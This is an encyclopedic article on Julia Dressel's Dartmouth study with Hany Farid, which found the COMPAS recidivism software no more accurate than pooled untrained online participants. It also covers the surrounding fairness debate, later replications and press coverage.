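# Julia Dressel: the Dartmouth study of COMPAS with Hany Farid and later work as a software engineer

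## Dressel's studies at Dartmouth and the question behind the thesis

Julia Dressel is a software engineer who, as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime, does better than people with no training in criminal justice. She and her supervisor, the computer scientist Hany Farid, reported in *Science Advances* in January 2018 that COMPAS was no more accurate than strangers answering an online survey. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), officials had by then used COMPAS to assess more than a million people. That wide use helps explain why undergraduate research drew hundreds of news stories. Dressel later worked at Apple and at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds data tools for state corrections agencies.

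### Two majors and a supervisor

Dressel left Menlo School in California in 2013 and graduated from Dartmouth in 2017. She double-majored in computer science and in women's, gender and sexuality studies, according to Menlo School's *Julia Dressel ’13 questioned crime-predicting algorithms* (2018).

She credits the second subject with the choice of topic. In Dartmouth College's 2018 profile, *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral*, she said the research might not have happened without those classes, which taught her to think critically about how bias shows itself. Some years later, on TEN7's podcast *Meeting the Moment Part 3*, she recalled that studying the two subjects together made her interested in technology that reinforces existing discrimination in society, which led her to the risk assessment tools in the criminal justice system. She gave both accounts after the paper's success,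 but they agree with each other, and one of the thesis's two main questions is about race, so there is little reason to doubt them.

Farid works on digital forensics, which includes telling authentic images from doctored ones. He taught at Dartmouth from 1999 to 2019. He then spent seven years at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to Dartmouth College's *Professor Hany Farid*.

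Dressel and Farid worked together for a year and a half. That probably includes the time spent turning the thesis into a journal article, since the thesis came only about a year after the news story that prompted it. Dressel told Dartmouth College that Farid was closely involved, gave feedback at every step, and had the experience to see that the research could be published. Farid said Dressel combined strong mathematical and computing skills with "a deep understanding and caring of the underlying ...". Romy Hildebrand reported that when Farid lectured on the work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2021, he presented it as the research of a former student and mentee.

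### What COMPAS does

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells the software, which dates from 1998. Its score for *recidivism*, which means committing another crime after an earlier one, dates from 2000.

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on a different risk assessment tool, describes how COMPAS works, as far as outsiders know. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest. Some questions go well beyond the criminal record, such as whether a parent has ever been to jail or prison, or how many friends take illegal drugs. One model predicts recidivism in general and another predicts violent recidivism. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input, and the company does not disclose the formula.

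Courts use such scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial, how long a sentence should be and whether to grant parole. On a 2021 UVA Law panel, *Artificial-Intelligence-panel*, Dressel said the scores also inform decisions about the level of supervision on probation or parole, early release from probation, and the programmes open to a person entering prison.

At the same panel, Alex Chohlas-Wood, who then directed the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, made a good argument for using the tools. He described a jurisdiction where one judge detained half of defendants and another released 90 percent, even after adjusting for the facts of the cases. A statistical tool could at least make such decisions more consistent. Supporters usually go further and say the tools are also more accurate and less biased than people.

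### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published "Machine Bias," an investigation that disputed the last of those claims. Its reporters obtained COMPAS scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 records, they found that 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, but did not count traffic tickets or missed court dates.

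ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend and a low score as a prediction that they will not, so each score can be counted as right or wrong. The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants with two full years of records. The base rates and the accuracy are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

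| Measure | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group that reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: among people who did not reoffend, share predicted to do so | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: among people who did reoffend, share predicted not to | 28% | 48% |
| Among people predicted to reoffend, share who did | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 64% | 67% |

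ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend had more often been rated low. The reporters also ran a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later recidivism, age and gender, and found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted" recidivism 61 percent of the time, meaning that 61 percent of the people predicted to reoffend did. The same counts give an accuracy of about 65 percent across all predictions.

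The company rejected the charge outright. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* lists several alleged errors, including badly specified regressions, but its main objection is that ProPublica chose measures that don't account for the two groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred the measure in the fourth row of the table, which is how often a prediction of reoffending comes true. The company argued that if this rate is about the same for Black and white defendants, the tool treats them alike. The gap on that measure is four points, slightly in favour of Black defendants. ProPublica answered some of the technical complaints in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. It explained that it had included people with shorter records in one analysis because the method used there takes time into account.

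A separate group of critics, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS by a related standard, calibration. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. COMPAS comes close to this for race but not for gender. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 percent of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men.

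### Why both sides could be right about the numbers

Even a better tool could not mathematically meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness if base rates differ between groups and the tool makes mistakes.

In a hypothetical example, 500 people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 400 in another group of 1,000 will. A tool catches 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, so the false negative rates are equal. In each group, 60 percent of its predictions of reoffending also come true, which is what Northpointe asked for. In the first group, the tool catches 300 reoffenders and flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in that group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 percent. In the second group, it catches 240 reoffenders and flags 400 people, 160 of them wrongly. Since 600 people in that group will not reoffend, the false positive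 rate is about 27 percent. Nobody designed this gap, which follows from the groups' different base rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), put the relation in one line:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of people predicted to reoffend who do. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different *p*, their FPR has to differ, unless every prediction of reoffending is correct and the FPR is therefore zero for both. A similar problem arises with calibration. A calibrated tool has to give high scores to a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Some people with high scores never reoffend, so a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders get high scores too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently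 reached a similar result at about the same time.

The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova also showed that if a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the label added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have. Serious records do not fully explain the gap, because it persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours, at every level of prior record she compared.

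So the choice between the measures is moral, and people who understand the mathematics still disagree about it. On the UVA Law panel, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that Northpointe's kind of measure concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness concerns what to do, so unequal error rates are the better warning sign of unfairness. Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, objects that forcing the error rates to match makes predictions less accurate for the group with the lower base rate, and that its members could fairly complain about this.

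But the company's appeal to base rates also has a weakness, because the data record arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Jessica Eaglin, a law professor on the same panel, stressed that rearrest depends partly on where the police look. If officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the arrest data and still reproduce that disparity.

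### From repairing the algorithm to testing the people

Dressel read the ProPublica story as a student and took it to Farid. Their first idea was to build something fairer, according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*. It did not work. However much data they added, Farid said, accuracy stayed where it was, and meanwhile other teams were showing that no algorithm could be fair by every measure. (The magazine quotes Farid as saying they were stuck at 55 percent. In Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* the figure is 65, which fits the published results much better.)

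Being stuck, they turned to a different question. People arguing over COMPAS were comparing its treatment of different groups, but few were asking whether it beat the human judgment it was supposed to improve on. Dressel put the question to Popular Science as "What's the baseline for human prediction?" and said that she and Farid could find no research proving that the tools were better.

That is stronger than what she wrote in her thesis, Dressel (2017), *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments*, dated 31 May 2017 and submitted to Dartmouth's computer science department with Farid as advisor. In the abstract, she says that no *contemporary* comparison of human and algorithmic predictions of recidivism existed. The qualifier is needed because psychologists had been comparing statistical prediction with professional judgment since Paul Meehl's 1954 book. Chouldechova,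 writing during the COMPAS dispute, cited that literature as showing that data-driven tools tend to be more accurate than professionals. Dressel could fairly say that nobody had recently compared people with a tool like COMPAS, which courts were using. The older findings gave her reason to expect the software to be more accurate.

Dressel mainly asked whether COMPAS predicts recidivism more accurately than people do, and how the racial biases of human predictions compare with those of COMPAS. The second question is hard to interpret because when two groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect predictor whose predictions of reoffending come true equally often for both must have different error rates for them. This applies to people as well as software. Finding the same gap in people's error rates as in COMPAS's would therefore not show that people were prejudiced, but it would undercut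 the claim that courts get less biased predictions by buying software.

After measuring how well people predict on their own, Dressel also explored in the thesis whether adding human judgment to an algorithm makes it more accurate. The abstract gives no result for this test. The idea was reasonable because a combination can help if people and software make mistakes on different defendants, and to some extent they do. Dartmouth College reported that in the published experiment, the participants and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2 percent of 1,000 defendants. Each prediction was a yes or no, so one of the two had to be right whenever they disagreed. Combining them could therefore improve accuracy if there were a way to tell in advance which one to believe.

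## The experiment comparing COMPAS with untrained people

For their *Science Advances* paper, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid showed untrained people short descriptions of real defendants and asked which of them would commit another crime. They then compared the answers with COMPAS's scores and with what the defendants went on to do.

### How the experiment worked

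Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants in Broward County. They divided these into 20 sets of 50 and recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged one set, so 20 people judged each defendant, for a total of 20,000 predictions.

Mallari, Tan and colleagues reused the experiment's wording when they repeated it, and they give that wording in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020). A short paragraph described each defendant with seven facts: sex, age, the charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, the number of earlier adult convictions, and the numbers of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges. A line underneath explained the charge. Participants then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" After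 each answer they learned whether they were right and saw their accuracy so far.

Participants earned $1 for making 50 predictions, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65 percent right. Dressel and Farid also hid three trick questions among the descriptions. One gave California's nickname and then asked whether California has a nickname. They discarded the answers of anyone who answered one of these questions incorrectly, which is probably why Popular Science reported 462 participants rather than 400. A second group of 400 people judged the same defendants but was also told each defendant's race.

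Some specialists doubted that the participants were untrained. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (*Federal Probation*, September 2018), Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out that the task was titled "Predicting Crime" and listed "criminal justice" among its keywords. This could have attracted people who knew the field, and Dressel and Farid did not ask about participants' backgrounds. The bonus could also have tempted people to look up the best predictors of reoffending. Several of these critics had spent their careers developing and studying risk assessment tools, and two had defended COMPAS against ProPublica, though they said none of them had ties to the company.

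Both things could have happened, but they probably didn't matter much. A participant who searched online would have learned to look at age, sex and criminal record, which were already on the screen. And at least half of the participants did too poorly to earn the bonus.

### How accurate the people and COMPAS were

| Who or what made the predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers "no" | 52% |
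| Individual participants, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Crowd prediction, race shown | 66.5% |
| Crowd prediction, race not shown | 67.0% |

About 48 percent of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would is right 52 percent of the time, as the first row shows. The other figures are only modestly higher.

Individuals varied a lot. The political scientist Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that the worst participants were right 38 percent of the time and the best 80 percent, with a median of 64. (Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the median as 62.8 percent, probably because Dressel and Farid calculated it differently when they compared people with COMPAS.)

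Individual participants were less accurate than COMPAS, and the difference was statistically significant. Dressel and Farid called the participants' accuracy "just barely" lower. Holsinger and colleagues thought this played down the most important result, and replied that even a small difference matters to the people it affects.

The claim that people did as well as COMPAS rests on the crowd prediction, the majority answer of the 20 people who judged a defendant. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of COMPAS, whether or not the participants knew the defendant's race. The crowd's two-point lead in the table amounts to 18 defendants. Since the crowd and COMPAS disagreed on 308 of the 1,000 defendants, the crowd must have been right on 163 of those and COMPAS on 145, a split that chance could easily produce.

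Pooling the judgments of 20 people raised accuracy only from 62 to 67 percent, because they tended to get the same defendants wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 80 percent of the time. They probably shared mistakes because they all read the same seven facts about each defendant. For example, nearly everyone misjudges a young man with a long record who stays out of trouble.

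Holsinger and colleagues have a point about pooling, because a judge decides alone and news stories about "random people" did not clearly distinguish one stranger's prediction from the pooled predictions of 20. But a court that pays for software presumably hopes for more than a three-point advantage over one stranger who has read a single paragraph.

Equivant drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that pooling predictions is a well-known way to improve them, so COMPAS's matching a crowd confirms that it works. The company also noted that COMPAS meets the accepted standard for such tools, an AUC of 0.70. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so a coin toss scores 0.5. Dressel and Farid answered in Motherboard's *Bail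 Algorithms Are As Accurate As Random People Doing an Online Survey* (2018) that the crowd's AUC was 0.71, which made people and COMPAS indistinguishable on this measure too. Equivant was right that the experiment didn't show COMPAS to be less accurate than the company had said, but it did show that a group of untrained people could meet the industry's standard.

Bansak raised a different problem. Courts often use a score as a degree of risk, and for that purpose the predicted probabilities need to match how often people actually reoffend. He treated the share of the 20 participants who said yes as the crowd's probability and compared it with two statistical models that used the same seven facts. The crowd was overconfident, with too many votes close to unanimous. He measured the error in the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability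 and *y* is 1 for people who reoffended and 0 for everyone else, so lower is better. The crowd scored 0.240, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every defendant a probability of 50 percent. Both models did significantly better than the crowd.

Bansak acknowledged that Dressel and Farid never presented the votes as probabilities, and he did not test COMPAS. His analysis therefore does not refute their comparison with COMPAS, but it counts against the paper's much broader claim that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

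### Errors for Black and white defendants

The crowd and COMPAS made similar mistakes. Pacific Standard reported that both had a false positive rate close to 40 percent for Black defendants and below 30 percent for white defendants. Mallari and colleagues calculated the rates for individual participants who did not know the defendant's race, then repeated that part of the experiment with new participants.

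| Individual participants, race not shown | 2018: Black defendants | 2018: white defendants | Repeat: Black defendants | Repeat: white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 31.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% |
| False negative rate | 31.1% | 42.7% | 32.2% | 42.3% |

None of the differences between the original experiment and the repeat was statistically significant. According to Chicago Policy Review, Dressel and Farid's second group, which knew the defendant's race, still predicted reoffending too often for Black defendants and too rarely for white ones.

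If COMPAS scored 100 Black and 100 white defendants who reoffended at the rates in ProPublica's data, 51 of the Black defendants and 39 of the white ones would reoffend, leaving 49 and 61 who would not. At the rates Pacific Standard reported, COMPAS would wrongly label about 20 of those 49 Black defendants high risk and at most 18 of the 61 white ones. ProPublica's more exact rates for the full data, 45 and 23 percent, give 22 and 14. With either set of rates, COMPAS would wrongly label more Black defendants than white ones high risk, even though more of the white defendants would not reoffend.

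False negatives, by contrast, are more common among white defendants. With ProPublica's rates, COMPAS wrongly labels 19 white and 14 Black reoffenders low risk. Altogether it is wrong about 36 Black and 33 white defendants, but its mistakes mostly overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

A rule can produce unequal false positive rates without using race. Suppose a rule labels anyone with three or more earlier convictions high risk. If 40 of every 100 Black defendants who will not reoffend have that many convictions, and 25 of every 100 such white defendants do, the false positive rates are 40 and 25 percent. Dressel gave essentially this explanation to Dartmouth College, saying that Black people in the United States are more likely to have prior crimes on their records and that the number of previous convictions is one of the two strongest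 predictors of recidivism. The participants also read those records, so the explanation applies to their errors too. It can't fully explain the gap for COMPAS, because Chouldechova found one even between Black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. Age, or other inputs that differ between the groups, may account for the rest.

It is less clear that people ignore race when they know it. Mallari and colleagues recruited another 1,600 participants, dropped the feedback, and showed some of them a photograph of someone of the defendant's age, race and gender. Participants predicted reoffending for 54.7 percent of defendants when race was omitted and 55.1 percent when it was stated only in words, which was not a significant difference. When race was stated and a photograph was shown, the figure fell to 53.1 percent, a small but significant drop. The drop came from female participants,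 who also rated Black defendants less likely to reoffend than white ones. Perhaps some participants noticed that race was prominent and tried not to seem prejudiced. Stating a defendant's race on a website is also a weak test of how a judge reacts to a person in the courtroom.

### Models with seven facts and with two

Dressel and Farid also built their own models to see how much information a prediction needs. They used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. With age and number of prior convictions as the only facts, it looks like this:

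*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × age + *c* × priors))

Fitting the model to past cases sets *a*, *b* and *c*, and the model predicts reoffending when *p* is above one half. *p* falls with age and rises with the number of convictions. Farid called this "kind of obvious" in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, a reprint of an article by Ed Yong of *The Atlantic*.

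A model that used all seven facts was right 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS in that comparison. The model that used two facts was right about 67 percent of the time. More complicated methods were no more accurate. Yong noted that a team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University had already matched COMPAS with a few simple rules based on age, sex and prior convictions.

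Equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested the two-fact model on the same data. That can cause overfitting, where a model picks up quirks of the cases it was trained on and looks more accurate than it would be on new people. But a model with only three numbers to fit can't overfit thousands of cases by much. Other researchers later trained a logistic regression on 6,214 of the defendants, using the facts given to the participants, and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It was right 68 percent of the time.

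Equivant also disputed the paper's description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs, saying that the risk score uses only six and that most of the questions assess a person's needs. Outsiders can't easily check this because the formula is secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, puts the number of inputs at "up to 137", citing a 2009 Northpointe document.

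Dressel and Farid told Motherboard that the number of inputs COMPAS used didn't matter, because predictions based on two facts or made by a group of strangers were just as accurate. That is a good answer on accuracy. But Farid had said that the participants worked with a fraction of the software's information. If Equivant is right, they had seven facts and the software had six, which makes it much less surprising that they matched its accuracy.

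Farid's explanation for why such different methods all ended up near 65 percent was that there may be no more signal to find, though he told Pacific Standard that the results suggest this without proving it. Bansak mentioned another possibility, that nobody has yet collected the facts that would help. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because every model used the same few facts about the same county's defendants.

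Holsinger and colleagues added that prediction is only one purpose of these tools. A probation officer can't change someone's age or past convictions but can help with drug use or unemployment, and a longer questionnaire helps the officer find such problems. This is a good reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't make the risk score more accurate.

### Feedback, base rates and the facts shown

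Holsinger and colleagues mainly objected that the design had "loaded the deck" for the participants. They argued that Dressel and Farid, by listing only relevant facts, gave people something close to a checklist, which is known to improve judgment. Telling participants after every answer whether they were right, they said, amounted to training. Judges rarely find out what happened to the people they release, and they have to read a lot of material that is irrelevant to risk.

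Sharad Goel, then at Stanford University, had made a similar point when he spoke to Yong at the time of the paper's publication. Judges see far more than the participants did, including witness testimony and statements from lawyers, and the extra information can make their predictions worse by creating more opportunities for bias. He thought the study showed that even nonexperts can compete with algorithms when someone tells them what to focus on.

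Goel then helped test these ideas. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people on Mechanical Turk. They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and gave feedback to only some participants.

On the original 1,000 defendants, untrained people were again about as accurate as COMPAS. People given feedback were right 64 percent of the time, counting only their last ten answers to allow for learning, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. People without feedback were right 62 percent of the time, so feedback explains little of the original finding.

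Feedback mattered much more when reoffending was rare. Lin and colleagues asked other participants which of the same defendants the police would arrest for a *violent* crime, which happened to only 11 percent. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, people with feedback 83 percent, and people without it 60 percent. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, but people without feedback still predicted far too much violence. COMPAS did no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime, which would also have been right 89 percent of the time. Still, a judge who overestimated danger as badly as the participants without feedback would jail many people unnecessarily.

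To test the effect of more information, Lin and colleagues used data on two groups of people on probation or other supervision whom officials had scored with a different risk assessment tool, the LSI-R. Some participants saw only each defendant's age, sex and number of past arrests, while others also saw ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. Without feedback, participants given the short descriptions ranked the defendants by risk about as well as the LSI-R did, but those given the longer ones did less well than the LSI-R.

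In the group where 9 percent went back to prison, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 percent of the reoffenders, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from chance. The riskiest half contained 74 percent when ranked by the LSI-R and 80 percent when ranked by the researchers' own statistical model. In the other group, where the base rate was 29 percent, the figures were 57 percent for participants, 62 percent for the LSI-R and 66 percent for the model. The model's better results also suggest that Farid's ceiling may apply only to predictions based on the few facts in the Broward County data.

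These results support Goel's conclusion more than his explanation. The extra facts did not make people's predictions worse, but people failed to use them and the model succeeded. Every added fact was relevant to risk, so Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of distractions in a real courtroom, as they acknowledged. They also averaged the ranking accuracy of individuals, whereas Dressel and Farid's AUC of 0.71 came from pooled votes. Pooling people's answers would probably have closed some of the gap.

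None of these experiments used judges. Sam Corbett-Davies, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told Motherboard that several studies of thousands of judges' decisions had found that algorithms with very few inputs did significantly better. Dressel told Motherboard that the most recent published comparison of people and algorithms on recidivism she and Farid could find was a Canadian study from 1984. Holsinger and colleagues accused Dressel and Farid of ignoring a large literature that favours statistical tools, including a well-known 2000 review of 136 studies. That literature is less one-sided on recidivism than this criticism implied. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), statistical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average across the review, but the three recidivism studies in it that measured accuracy found people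 and statistical methods about equally accurate.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, later gave descriptions of the same 1,000 defendants to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. On their own, none of the models did better than the crowd or COMPAS, and all three predicted reoffending more often than it happened. Adding the participants' answers or the COMPAS scores to the prompt made the models more accurate, in some cases more accurate than the people. This fits the idea Dressel explored in her thesis, that human and algorithmic predictions might be worth combining.

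## Press interviews and the Harvard talk in 2018

*Science Advances* published the paper on Wednesday 17 January 2018, and Dartmouth College issued a press release the same day. *Wired*, *The Atlantic* and Motherboard covered it that week, and *The New York Times* followed on Friday. Equivant declined to speak to Ed Yong of *The Atlantic* and responded with a statement on its website. Motherboard added the statement to its story after publication.

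Dartmouth College counted hundreds of print, online and broadcast stories around the world. CrossMigration, a database of migration research, counted 72 news outlets and 29 blogs that covered Dressel and Farid's paper, but gives no date for its count. Both figures can be right, since one outlet may run several stories and automatic counts often miss broadcasts.

When reporters called Farid, he passed them on to Dressel, who was working at Apple by then. She told Dartmouth College that this helped them take her seriously, and that she never felt they doubted her credibility "because this was only undergraduate research". Some coverage still centred on Farid. Science Friday, a public radio programme, described the authors as Farid "and a colleague", and The World (2018) based its article on the Science Friday interview and quoted him but not Dressel.

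The amount of coverage surprised Dressel, but the public's interest did not. "When people hear there is a technology that isn't trustworthy, they pay attention," she said. That probably explains some of the coverage. It also helped that ProPublica had already made COMPAS notorious, and that a comparison between court software and strangers on the internet is easy to understand. Popular Science opened its story with the people online who voted to name a ship Boaty McBoatface.

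### What Dressel told reporters

Dressel's main complaint was that people trust these tools for bad reasons. When they hear "big data" and "machine learning", she told AlterNet, they often assume the methods are "both accurate and unbiased simply because of the amount of data". She thought it dangerous for judges to assume this about COMPAS. Farid made the same point with a thought experiment, in which a judge hears first that secret, expensive software rates a defendant high risk, and then that some people online said so. He expected the judge to give the strangers' opinion less weight, although the two predictions are equally accurate. (The number of strangers was 10, 12 or 20, depending on the interview.)

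This is a reasonable worry, but the experiment did not test how much judges trust a score. There is some evidence that officials don't simply obey the tools. Holsinger and colleagues pointed to research on probation officers who override a tool's rating, usually to supervise someone more strictly than the tool recommends.

Dressel also told Motherboard that companies should have to prove their algorithms "are actually accurate and effective", and she told Pacific Standard that COMPAS should outperform people with no training "at the very, very least". COMPAS did outperform one untrained person, but not the pooled answers of 20. Neither comparison shows whether it beats a judge. Her argument about proof doesn't depend on COMPAS doing worse than untrained people, however. A company that sells software as an improvement on human judgment should have evidence for that claim, and an AUC of 0.70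 shows only that the software ranks defendants better than chance.

Dressel wanted the question of accuracy settled before the argument about race. If the tools aren't accurate, she said in the *Atlantic* article that Route Fifty reprinted, "then they're not fair to anyone". ProPublica judged fairness differently, by comparing groups. A coin toss would give Black and white defendants the same error rates, but jailing someone because of a coin toss would still be unfair. Dressel was right that equal error rates aren't enough, but courts are already using the tools, so they can't put off the question of race until the tools improve.

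In her view, secrecy makes the problem worse because defendants can't argue with a prediction if they don't know how the software made it. Yong's article described the case of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin police arrested in 2013 in a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge, who had looked at the score, sentenced him to six years. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could examine the algorithm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, noting that he would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, though it urged caution in using the software.

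Dressel told AlterNet that white defendants in the study's data had an average of 2.59 prior crimes and Black defendants 4.95, and that the racial bias in both the human and the software predictions "is a result of this discrepancy". She was more careful with Popular Science, saying the difference in records was "most likely" the cause. The more careful claim is better, since Chouldechova had found a gap even between Black and white defendants with similar records.

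She also thought it might be possible to build algorithms free of racial bias. That depends on what counts as bias, because an imperfect tool can't satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's when base rates differ.

Richard Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this problem in *Wired*'s article on the study. Berk created the algorithm that Philadelphia's adult probation and parole department uses. In his comment, which Penn Criminology reproduced, he asked, "What are the different kinds of unfairness?" He also asked how a model performs on each. He said there are trade-offs between them, so nobody can evaluate a tool's fairness without considering them all.

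Berk had an interest in defending such tools, but he was right about this. Dressel and Farid judged fairness mainly by false positive and false negative rates, so their finding that COMPAS was no fairer than untrained people holds for those measures and might not hold for others. His comment does not affect their finding on accuracy. It also does not show that COMPAS is fair, because a court that accepts a trade-off still has to justify it to the people it harms.

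### The talk at Harvard

On 6 March 2018, Dressel spoke at a lunchtime event at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The event page, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, includes Donica O'Malley's summary of the talk, which is mostly in O'Malley's own words.

According to the notes, Dressel emphasised that the study's lesson was that neither humans nor machines predict recidivism well, not that humans are just as good at it as machines. Both were right only about 67 percent of the time. An even more important finding, according to the notes, was that both predicted reoffending too often for Black defendants and too rarely for white ones, although the participants she described were not shown the defendants' race.

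A court that thinks humans predict as well as the software might drop the software and keep jailing people on a judge's hunch. But if neither predicts well, the court has reason to be wary of jailing anyone because of a prediction from either.

Dressel ended by asking whether accuracy or transparency matters more, what error rate society will tolerate if no predictor is perfect, who is responsible for regulating these technologies, and who should be accountable when they don't work as expected.

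Her own results partly answer the question about transparency. A formula that used only age and prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone could publish it, so courts in Broward County did not have to give up accuracy for a tool they could explain. The choice could be harder where a complicated model does much better. But Yale Scientific's *An Algorithmic Jury* describes an eight-step checklist by Zhiyuan Lin, who led the 2020 re-test of Dressel's experiment. Prosecutors can score it by hand, and it performs as well as many complicated models.

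Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University who appeared on Science Friday with Farid, called the tolerable error rate a policy choice. COMPAS was wrong about 348 of the 1,000 defendants in the experiment. A court could treat fewer people as high risk and so jail fewer who would never have reoffended, but it would also release more who would. The public usually can't see how that choice is made. Goodman and a colleague had asked 42 state and local jurisdictions about the algorithms they used, hoping to learn what policies were built into them, and most sent little or nothing back. A few sent their contracts with the software companies.

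Farid told Science News, in *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?*, that the Department of Justice or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could test programs on a large, diverse set of defendants and approve only the programs that predict well enough. He also suggested to Pacific Standard that outside experts could examine the code under non-disclosure agreements, as he does in patent cases. This would protect a company's secrets and could catch programming errors, but defendants still couldn't see how the software had reached their scores.

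Accountability is probably the hardest of the four, because nobody has to answer for a bad score if a court can find, as in the Loomis ruling, that the sentence would have been the same without it.

### Headlines, the press release and the data

Most headlines compared people with the software and left out how poorly both had done. Several also got the comparison slightly wrong. According to Holsinger and colleagues, *The New York Times* ran the headline "Can Software Predict Crime? Maybe So, but No Better Than a Human". One person alone did slightly worse than COMPAS, and only the pooled answers of 20 people matched it. In the title of their reply, Holsinger and colleagues described the algorithm as more accurate than humans and as good as a group of 20, which is a fair description of the same numbers but gives almost the opposite impression.

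Other outlets presented people as more accurate than the software. DW's *How accurate is crime prediction software?* (2018) had the subheading "Random people more accurate than computers", but the text below it gave their accuracy as about the same. The participants' lead was small enough to be due to chance. DW also wrote that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had urged against using COMPAS, when the court had urged caution. Mother Jones' *Software…Is No Better Than Random People at Predicting Recidivism* (2018) said that the participants had "the same data" as the software. They had seven facts about each defendant, and outsiders don't know exactly which facts the software uses.

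Science News drew the strongest conclusion, that for now humans "may make better crime predictors than machines". It reasoned that if untrained people could match COMPAS, parole officers, judges or detectives might beat it. However, Dressel and Farid tested no professionals, and Holsinger and colleagues reported that when officers override a tool, their decisions usually predict reoffending less well than the tool's rating.

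A few outlets came closer to what Dressel said at Harvard. Route Fifty called the software "just as bad" as untrained volunteers in the headline of *Study* (2018). John Timmer of Ars Technica, whom PBS quoted, wrote that the software was "not especially" good. Inverse used a similar headline, *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism*, but then described COMPAS as "useless at best", which is too harsh because COMPAS did clearly better than always answering "no".

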